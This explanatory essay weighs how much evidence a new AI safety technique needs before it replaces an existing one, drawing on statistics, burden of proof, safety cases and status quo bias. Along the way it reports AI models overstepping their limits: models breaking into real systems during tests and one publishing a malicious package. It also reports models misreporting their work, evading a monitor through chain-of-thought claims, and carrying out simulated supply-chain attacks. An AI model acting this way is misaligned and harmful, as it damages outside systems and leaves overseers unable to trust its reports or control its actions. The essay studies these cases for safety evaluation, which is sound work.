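# How much evidence a new AI safety technique needs before it replaces an existing one

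## Safety techniques and the decision to replace one

An AI safety technique is a method a developer uses to try to keep an AI model from doing harm, whether the harm would start with a user who wants help with a crime or with the model's own conduct on an ordinary task. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use many such techniques at once and keep revising them. The technique in use (the existing method) often has faults that its developer knows about. The technique proposed to replace or supplement it (the new method) has a shorter record and may have faults that nobody has found yet. How much evidence a developer should want before switching depends heavily on what is being changed and how the existing method fails. Doctors face a similar question when they compare a promising new drug with an older, partly effective one,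 and some of their tools are also useful for AI safety.

### Where safety enters training

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, and it writes by choosing one fragment after another. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, which are adjusted in training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them until the model predicts the next fragment well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a ransom note as easily as a chemistry lesson. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of wanted behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September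 2026), the safety report that accompanied the company's flagship model, describes reinforcement learning as the stage at which the company's models learn to produce a long chain of thought, a set of working notes, before answering.

Developers can apply safety methods at any of these stages. They can filter the pretraining text. In alignment midtraining, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, they train the model on documents that describe how a well-behaved AI acts and why. In training on human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning uses those predictions to grade the first model's answers. In training on written principles, a model does much of that grading by judging answers against a text, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests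 and rewards it for declining. A later variant, safe-completion training, rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy.

Some methods are closer to drills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes "alignment environments". To make one, the company takes an ordinary reinforcement-learning task and adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible. It then rewards the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone.

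Other methods leave the model as it is. Filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, screen what users send and what the model returns. Monitors check the actions of a model that is working on its own, and sometimes its chain of thought, and raise an alarm or stop the work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model's own alignment the company's "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. The meaning of a test score depends on which layers were tested. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get round a model's refusals, without the classifiers it uses in production, so the scores measure the model's own resistance rather than that of the full system an attacker would face.

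Auditing is also a safety technique. Before release, the developer tests the model in staged situations and looks for bad behaviour. An audit is meant to warn the developer of faults, not to change the model, and it fails when it misses a fault.

### Adding, retiring and replacing

A developer who adds a safety technique keeps the existing ones. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that spots attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. If such a classifier proves useless, the developer has wasted some money and may have had to deal with false alarms, but the older protections are still in place. Adding new training is riskier because it can disturb behaviour that earlier training produced.

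Retiring a method means removing it without adding another. Anthropic made roughly this kind of decision with Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the worst of those break-ins. It trained one version with early alignment environments and one without them. The second version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so the environments were not the only difference. There was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazier and little evidence that they helped. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic shipped it. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that this was a mistake. The tests had not distinguished the two versions, but this did not show that they were equally safe.

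Replacing a safety technique means adding a new one and removing the old one, so a developer who has overrated the new method ends up worse off than before. Replacement also requires evidence of how the new method performs alone, which addition does not. A trial that compares the existing method alone with both methods together can justify adding the new one, but a developer who later drops the old method because of that trial is relying on a setup that nobody has tested.

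### What a supporter of a new method might be claiming

In an invented example, a model does the forbidden thing in 40 of 100 relevant cases without any safety method, in 10 with the existing method, and in 5 with the new one. The new method works, since it reduces failures from 40 to 5, and it is better than the existing method. But if the developer could tolerate only 1 failure in 100, the model would still not be safe enough to release. If the new method instead left 12 failures and the developer could tolerate 15, the method would still work and the model would be safe enough to release, even though the new method would be worse than the existing one. Whether a model is safe enough depends on all its safety layers, its capabilities, and a threshold for tolerable failures, which developers cannot set just by comparing methods.

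These claims are easy to confuse because developers announce them together. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows the difference between them. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it would not. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify in published remarks. However, it had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain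 described the balance between persistence and staying within bounds as difficult, and that OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the regression.

OpenAI rejected a model before it knew the cause. Nobody can tell from the decision which safety method had failed, or whether any had. The methods may have worked as well as ever but not been enough to counter the push for persistence.

A regression also does not by itself decide whether a model is released. OpenAI disclosed in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, and released it with additional safeguards. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of the safety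 tests, which said that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The problem may well be much smaller in GPT-6.2, but outsiders cannot check that without knowing OpenAI's threshold for release.

An improvement on one test may not hold on another. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6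 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim relies on) in simulation. The two results are compatible because the tests covered different situations. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Even the modest claim that a method works at all can be hard to establish. The essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes a hypothetical change in training after which researchers catch a model deceiving them less often. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would get caught.

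### Failure rates, control groups and chance

A developer might compare a new filter with its existing one on 2,000 attempts by testers to get dangerous help, with 1,000 attempts randomly assigned to each filter. If the existing filter lets 60 attempts through and the new one lets 40 through, their failure rates are 6% and 4%. A method's failure rate is the share of relevant cases in which it doesn't prevent what it is meant to prevent.

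The 1,000 attempts that went to the existing filter are the control group, which shows what would have happened without the change. The comparison is fair because the attempts were assigned to the filters at random. If the developer had instead tested the existing filter on last month's attempts and the new filter on this month's, a change in the testers' skill could have looked like a difference between the filters.

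Even a fair draw leaves room for luck, and a confidence interval expresses how much. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated in such a way that, over many repetitions of the study, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. For a difference between two failure rates the calculation starts from the standard error,

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0097,

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference. The new filter's advantage therefore lies somewhere between about 0.1 and 3.9 percentage points. It is probably better, though perhaps only just. With 200 attempts per filter and the same two rates, the interval would run from 2.3 points worse to 6.3 points better, and the developer could not rule out that the new filter was a step backwards.

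Training methods are harder to compare, because the developer has to assign whole training runs instead of single requests. Each run applies a training method from start to finish to produce one model, which is very expensive for a leading model. Anthropic found a cheaper way when it revisited the alignment environments it had left out of Mythos 5. It trained a second branch from the midpoint of the model's reinforcement learning, using more alignment environments, and compared this branch with the finished Mythos 5. A grading model scored each version from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, the habit of bending evidence to justify the next step. The midway model averaged about 5.2, the branch with more environments 2.8, and the finished Mythos 5 4.1.

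Only about 1.3 points of the 2.4-point before-and-after improvement can be credited to the environments, because the score also fell by 1.1 points in the finished Mythos 5. Since each branch had only one model, some of that 1.3 could still be due to chance variation between runs.

### What "known to be unreliable" can mean

People arguing for a new method often start by saying that the existing one is unreliable. That can mean several things, and Anthropic's post of 9 September 2026 contains an example of each.

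The post examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic audits its models before release, but concedes that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

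The failure rate of these audits is unknown. One serious miss proves that they sometimes miss serious faults, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many faults there were to find. Anthropic had already reported milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, but it missed how bad they could get. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such exercises to its audits, and it expects that other gaps remain.

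A technique can also be criticised for a high measured failure rate. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. If those runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 76% to 88%, so chance does not explain the high rate. Whatever safety training the model had received mostly failed in that situation. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs, a difference far too small to show which is safer. However, the interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic warns that its automated auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably inflates the rates. Anthropic also says it does not know how often such conditions arise in real use.

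A safety technique can fail in a known way and still work tolerably in other cases. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, reviews transcripts after the fact. On the PyPI transcript it flagged only around 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 kept writing in its chain of thought that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the actions and their results, the share rose to about 50%. The better remedy here is to add a second monitor that never sees the model's reasoning and keep the first. In another of the incidents, the first monitor raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. A monitor without access to the reasoning would probably have missed that incident.

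## Who has to prove what

Two people can agree on every test result for a new safety method and still disagree about adopting it, because each thinks the other bears the burden of proof. The side with this burden must supply evidence and loses if it does not.

### Two duties and a standard

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The duty to produce evidence requires a party to offer enough evidence for the question to be worth deciding. A claimant who offers none loses before the other side has to answer. The party with the duty to persuade loses if the judge or jury still cannot decide after hearing everything. The duty to produce evidence can pass back and forth as each side answers the other, while the duty to persuade normally stays with the side that had it at the start.

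The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In a British or American civil case, a claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts are reluctant to express that standard as a percentage, but it is clearly far above 50%. Argumentation theorists, who study how people reason with each other when they disagree, apply the same ideas to debates without a judge. People in such debates rarely state their standard, so one may want 51% certainty and another 99% without either noticing the difference.

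The earlier example of two filters shows that the same results, judged by the same standard, can lead to opposite decisions depending on who bears the burden of proof. In the smaller version of that test, the existing filter let through 12 of 200 attempts and the new filter 8 of 200. If the developer had no view beforehand about which was better, these results make it about 82% likely that the new one is. Suppose the developer has set a standard of 95%. If supporters of the new filter bear the burden, 82% is not enough and the existing filter stays. If defenders of the existing filter have to show that it is at least as good, they can be only about 18% sure, so the new filter replaces it.

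With 1,000 attempts per filter and the same failure rates, the new filter is about 98% likely to be better, so it would be chosen whichever side has the burden of proof. The burden also hardly matters when the standard is "more likely than not", because one side nearly always meets it. So people who argue about who bears the burden may actually disagree about how high the standard should be.

### Three places to put the burden

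Richard Whately, an English logician and churchman, gave the classic defence of putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) he wrote that existing institutions have a presumption in their favour, because change is not good in itself and whoever demands it should show cause. A presumption in his sense settles only who has to give reasons, not whether existing institutions are probably better.

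People make the same demand of AI developers. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a blog post in which OpenAI described its approach to safety without mentioning staged deployment, which means releasing a model to small groups first and checking the results. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance, said of OpenAI that "they haven't made the case that new standards are better than earlier standards". To make this complaint, Trager only has to point out that OpenAI changed its standards without giving good enough reasons, and doesn't have to show that the new ones are worse.

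A different view puts the burden on whoever deploys an AI system, whatever safety methods they used. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that they keep risks below set thresholds, as companies do in other dangerous industries. The designer of a nuclear reactor must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper suggests purely illustrative thresholds, such as 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A developer could offer evidence about what the model does, what goes on inside it, and how training shaped it.

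Such evidence usually takes the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might build one for AI. The developer first describes the whole system, including its monitors and human staff, and the setting in which it will operate. The developer then specifies which outcomes would be unacceptable and states any assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. Finally, the developer divides the system into parts and argues that they are unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome, first individually and then in combination. Evaluators, such as a regulator or an industry committee, decide whether the probability of catastrophe is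 below an acceptable threshold, for which the paper gives 0.1% as an example.

In a safety case, a developer may argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that it is capable but the controls around it would stop it, or that it is capable but reliably behaves well. For very advanced systems, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, which relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust. A new training method for better behaviour mostly supports the argument from good behaviour, and a new monitor mostly supports the argument from control. Replacing an existing method or monitor therefore changes a premise of the safety case, and the developer has to check whether the conclusion still follows.

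*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts applying safeguards as part of development. Some developers have accepted such a duty. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies as of 2025, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop "an affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

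Testing alone can rarely meet this burden of proof. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a single failure. For 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. The thresholds above are even harder to test because they concern the chance of a catastrophe, not the share of bad answers, and nobody can run 300,000 deployments to see how many end in catastrophe. Developers have to fill the gap with arguments, which are incomplete. Clymer and colleagues rate a range of them for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

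A third view is that neither side bears a special burden of proof, because the developer must use one method or the other. The health economist Karl Claxton defended this view for medical treatments in *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999). He argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the higher expected net benefit on present evidence, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, and should decide separately whether further research is worthwhile. In AI safety, the equivalent is to choose the method with the lower expected loss, meaning the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A developer following this rule would install the new filter after 200 attempts each, provided that a mistake in either direction was equally harmful and switching took no resources.

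A comparison shows only which method is better, and both may still leave more failures than the developer can tolerate. A safety case would then block the release of both. But a safety case doesn't help a developer choose between two methods that pass, or decide which to use on a model it will keep running internally regardless. A developer can therefore consistently put the burden of proof on the deployer when deciding about release and on nobody when choosing a method. Whately's view is the one that conflicts with comparison, because it gives the existing method an advantage in the choice itself.

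### Is keeping the old method a change?

Applied to safety methods, Whately's view gives a short argument:

1. Whoever changes a practice must justify the change.
2. Adopting the new method is a change, and keeping the old one is not.
3. So supporters of the new method must justify it, and defenders of the old one need not justify anything.

The first premise is reasonable as long as the presumption can be overcome. When a developer's own simulations show a model often taking severely harmful actions, as Anthropic's did with Mythos 5, critics of the model's safety training have enough evidence that its defenders must respond. The critics may still fail to persuade, because they have not shown that any particular replacement would do better.

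The second premise is much weaker, because developers keep changing the models they apply their methods to. Suppose an existing training method left a failure rate of 3% in the current model, and the developer is about to train a much more capable one. A new method has done well on a small experimental model. The developer could use either method on the next model, but nobody has tested either one on it. The 3% figure applies only to the old method with the current model. With the next model, the old method's failure rate might stay at 3% or rise to 15%, and the developer will not know until somebody measures it.

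Some evidence suggests that methods can weaken in this way even if no one changes them. OpenAI has found that its models get harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer who keeps the same monitor while the model improves may therefore end up with less protection than before. Good behaviour may not carry over even between closely related models, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

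The second premise is closest to the truth when the model stays the same, as when a developer swaps one filter for another in front of a deployed model. Even then, the evidence for the old filter goes out of date. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may find new jailbreaks and that models that keep learning may become more dangerous. They want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to revoke certification when it does not.

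How much a supporter of the new method has to prove should depend on how far each option is from anything already tested. Training the next model with the old method changes only the model, while using the new method changes the training method too, making it harder to tell which change caused a bad result. That justifies asking for somewhat more evidence about the new method, but the developer still has to test the old method on the new model. Some of the remaining preference for the old method may be status quo bias, which means favoring an option only because it is already in use.

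### Isolated demands for rigor

In a 2014 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander warned against "isolated demands for rigor", very strict standards that people apply only to claims they dislike. He imagined a cattle-rustling Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who is supposed to have said that nobody can step into the same river twice. When ranchers catch him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cattle cannot be theirs. Yet he expects his banker to recognise him as the same man who deposited his money. The problem is that Heraclitus applies his standard of identity only when it suits him, not that the standard is strict.

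In AI safety, the equivalent is to hold a new method to a standard the existing one never had to meet. A reviewer might reasonably insist that a new training method work in five separate training runs, on tests its inventors have never seen, without making the model less useful. But the comparison is unfair if the company adopted the existing method after one run and a handful of familiar tests, and nobody has checked it since. The new method can then lose simply because reviewers examined it more closely.

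A reviewer can avoid holding a new method to a stricter standard than the existing one by asking whether the existing method would pass the same test and, if nobody knows, running the test on both. Suppose the reviewer rejects a new method because it fails in 4% of cases when the company's target is 1%. If the existing method fails in 10%, the target is a reason to withhold the model until something better is available, not a reason to keep the existing method. Anthropic left its early alignment environments out of Mythos 5 and added a penalty for clarifying questions to the same version. A reviewer checking for a double standard would ask what evidence the company had wanted for the penalty.

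It is sometimes fair, however, to treat the two methods differently. If an existing method has been in use for two years and somebody has recorded its failures, it has in effect been tested for two years. The reviewer can reasonably ask for new evidence about a new method that has no such record. If the company finds that it adopted the existing method too casually, it should not be equally casual about the next one, and it can apply the stricter standard to both.

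### What supporters know and want

People who propose a new method usually know more about it than anyone else, which is a better reason than habit to ask them for more evidence. They know how many versions they tried, which tests they dropped and which results looked strange. They can easily disclose this information, which an outsider would find very hard to discover. Courts sometimes put a burden on the party with easier access to the facts for the same reason.

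Supporters of a new technique also have an interest in its success. A research team may have spent a year on the method, and its managers may have a launch date. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports that months before OpenAI's models attacked outside organisations, two employees emailed executives their concern that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing, and the executives ignored them. A summary published with the article gives release deadlines as the reason, while OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The case concerns security warnings rather than a new safety method, but it shows why a company's confidence in its own protections is weak evidence for them.

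The prospect of saving money can also make a method look better than it is. The monitoring that OpenAI expanded after those attacks adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anyone who could replace such a system with one that added only 2% would have a strong motive to believe that the replacement worked as well. The savings are a legitimate consideration, and the company could spend them on other protections. But supporters should state them separately, so that people judging the safety evidence know how much of the support for the method is due to the savings.

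These points justify requiring the new technique's supporters to produce the evidence. They are a weaker reason to give supporters the whole burden of persuasion, because the people who built the existing method have interests too. Those people may know about failures they never wrote down, and they may lose influence if their method is replaced. The developer should require both groups to disclose what they know and have someone outside both groups decide.

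### When demanding evidence prevents it

If people have to meet a high standard of proof before they may look for evidence, the standard can keep them from finding it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument about government regulation of AI. Some politicians and researchers oppose new rules because they say there is too little evidence of the harms the rules are meant to prevent. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence depends on what companies disclose, which harms are easy to measure and what has already gone wrong. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. A government that waits for evidence before requiring such reports may wait a long time, because the evidence would come from those reports.

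Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation limits how they go about it, as nutrition labelling rules do, and much of it only requires them to document and report. Limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which would improve understanding and is usually much less burdensome. The two sides therefore disagree less than the paper's title suggests. The article that Casper and colleagues criticise most directly calls for a high standard of evidence when policy is "highly committal", which most reporting requirements are not.

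The argument can be adapted to safety methods. Like a reporting rule, a small trial of a new training method on a model that no customer will use produces information and commits the developer to very little. Replacing the existing method in a product used by millions of people is more like a ban. If a review committee demands the same proof for both, it will never approve the trial that could supply that proof. The standard should be low for a contained experiment and rise with the number of people affected and the difficulty of reversing the change.

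Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation, where the companies benefited from the delay. The analogy does not hold when a company wants to adopt a new safety method because it is cheaper or makes the model easier to sell. The company then gains if its reviewers ask for too little evidence. The point about selective disclosure still applies, but here it gives reviewers a reason to distrust the evidence in favour of the new method.

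### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has proposed putting the burden of proof on its own training teams. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, meaning one that trains a model at the leading edge of capability. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

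*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how the procedure is supposed to work. The training team writes a case explaining how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it watches the model during the run. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company is supposed to start a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

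Under this procedure, the training team must produce evidence and persuade every reviewer before the run can go ahead. The existing method also loses its usual advantage, because a team must write a case even if it wants to train the next model exactly as it trained the last one.

The standard of proof is less clear. Each reviewer has a veto, so the most sceptical one decides. But the procedure as OpenAI and 卜 describe it has no numerical threshold like the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example, so two reviewers could agree on the risk in the same case and still vote differently. OpenAI seems to see the need for a firmer standard. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

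Independence is another weak point. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that evaluators read it alongside the developer's safety case. They cite Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to replace safety cases so that evaluators would concentrate on what could go wrong. OpenAI's dissent report has a similar purpose, but an employee writes it and executives of the same company judge it. OpenAI's guidelines also give auditors enough access to check a case's claims, which helps if the auditors are independent and someone has to act on their findings.

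The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal use or release of models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has since introduced safety cases and that models need a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from there to release. At each stage the company asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for that model, which is the question a safety case is meant to answer. Soon afterwards OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. As InfoCom reports, they did not specify who would enforce this.

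Outsiders have mostly had to take the company's word for how well the procedure works. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure the September proposals would be enough, but thought they would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI really implemented all of them.

A rule that no frontier run may continue without a safety case could also create the problem that Casper and colleagues describe. A team might need results from a large run to show that a new training method is safe, but be unable to start the run until it has shown this. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in August 2026, before it published the guidelines. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather "more evidence of alignment". A team with a new method could also start with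 smaller runs, although a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

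## Status quo bias and sound reasons to keep a method

When a developer keeps an old safety method instead of adopting a promising new one, its staff may have weighed the evidence well, or they may just be used to the old method. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reserves the term "status quo bias" for an irrational preference for the status quo. A developer that keeps a method because the drawbacks of switching outweigh the benefits is not biased in this sense. The two cases look alike from outside because the developer keeps the old method in both.

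### Experiments on staying put

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about invented decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance from a great-uncle. Some students saw a neutral version, in which all the options were new. Others saw the same options with one presented as the present arrangement. For example, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the investments, and moving it would cost next to nothing.

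Most options were chosen most often when they were the status quo and least often when another option was. When students chose between four car colours, 22% took red if no colour was the status quo, 53% if red was and 15% if another colour was. Across all the questions, an option's share of the choices as the status quo was roughly 0.177 + 0.83 × its share when there was no status quo. Two equally popular options would therefore split about 59 to 41 in favour of the status quo, and a status quo option that only 39% would choose in a neutral comparison could still narrowly win. If safety reviewers behaved like these students, a new method would need the support of more than 61% of them in a neutral comparison to displace the old one.

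That is quite uncertain, because the students answered unpaid, hypothetical questions. But the basic effect seems solid. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with two online groups of just over 300 Americans each and found strong support for the effect in three of the four questions.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices by Harvard employees, who could change their health plan every year. Only about 3% did. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had joined before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 12.4% of recent joiners. Samuelson and Zeckhauser take this as strong evidence of bias, but some employees probably had a sensible reason to stay. The plan let people choose their own doctor, and someone who had worked there for ten years may have had a doctor worth keeping. When Blue Cross offered a cheaper version with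 the same freedom, 466 people moved to it within a year, far more than moved to any rival plan.

One cause of status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a new filter would stop 50 attacks that the old one misses but miss 30 that the old one stops, so it would stop 20 more overall. A reviewer who counts each new miss twice would weigh 60 losses against 50 gains and reject the new filter. Loss aversion cannot be the whole explanation, since Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias even in questions that mentioned no gains or losses.

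Another cause is omission bias, judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine that prevents it completely but kills some children through side effects. They asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which the government should make the vaccine compulsory. Any rate up to 9 in 10,000 would save lives, but only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high. Another 57% gave a limit between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine.

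The answers changed when Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the disease. Now 47% accepted a death rate of 9 in 10,000. The number of lives saved was the same in both versions, so the students had been objecting to new victims, children who would have lived without the vaccine. A new safety method will usually have new victims too, because even if it fails less often than the old one, it is likely to fail in some cases that the old one handled.

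Researchers still disagree about how general omission bias is. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that the vaccination studies show it. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). It also found some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions, but people in companies often decide with blame in mind. If a manager expects more trouble when a method she introduced fails than when one she inherited fails, she has a personal reason to keep the inherited one, whatever she thinks of the evidence.

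Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so most experiments cannot separate status quo bias from omission bias, the preference for inaction. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separated them by including cases in which the current arrangement would end unless someone objected. The study gave 50 people choices such as two medical insurance policies, and varied which policy was current and which would take effect if the person did nothing. When people's choices changed depending on which option would result from inaction, 72% of the changes favoured inaction. When their choices changed depending on which policy was current, 51% of the changes favoured the current one, about what chance would give. People leaned towards the current option only when both options required action, and the figure was then 62%.

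A team training its next model has to act whichever method it uses, but if the old method is already in the training scripts, keeping it takes no effort and doesn't feel like a choice. If the team must justify its method before every run, as OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning require, keeping the old method also takes deliberate action. These results suggest that such a rule should remove much of the advantage the old method gets from being the default, though perhaps not all of it.

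### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias in a particular argument. They applied it to human enhancement. Many people think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall, but the same people would be appalled at a plan to lower it.

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity which people oppose because they expect bad consequences overall.
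2. Ask them about a change to the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If they expect bad consequences from that too, they have to explain why no change in either direction would be an improvement.
4. If they cannot explain it, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Step 3 is based on the idea that a quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima (values from which any small change makes things worse), so the present value is unlikely to be one of them.

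Refusal training can be made more or less strict. Suppose a model refuses 30% of borderline requests, such as questions about poisons that either a novelist or a murderer might ask. Reviewers oppose lowering the rate to 25% because more criminals would get help, and they oppose raising it to 35% because too many honest users would be turned away. They should then explain why 30% is right.

There may be a sound reason to keep the 30% figure. Bostrom and Ord's coincidence argument is strongest for quantities that nobody has chosen, and engineers may have picked 30% after trying other values. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 borderline requests are actually harmful, and that the company considers one harmful answer as bad as 20 wrongful refusals. Its tests might give the figures below. The last column shows the results if a harmful answer is considered as bad as 40 wrongful refusals.

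| Requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Honest requests refused | Total loss, weight 20 | Total loss, weight 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 160 | 360 | 560 |
| 300 | 5 | 205 | 305 | 405 |
| 350 | 3 | 253 | 313 | 373 |

With a weight of 20, refusing 300 is the best of the three options, so the reviewers have passed the test. But a more capable model gives criminals better advice, so each harmful answer does more damage. If the right weight for the next model is 40, the company should refuse 350, even if the model's answers follow the same pattern. The reviewers' explanation for refusing 300, though sound for the current model, would no longer hold.

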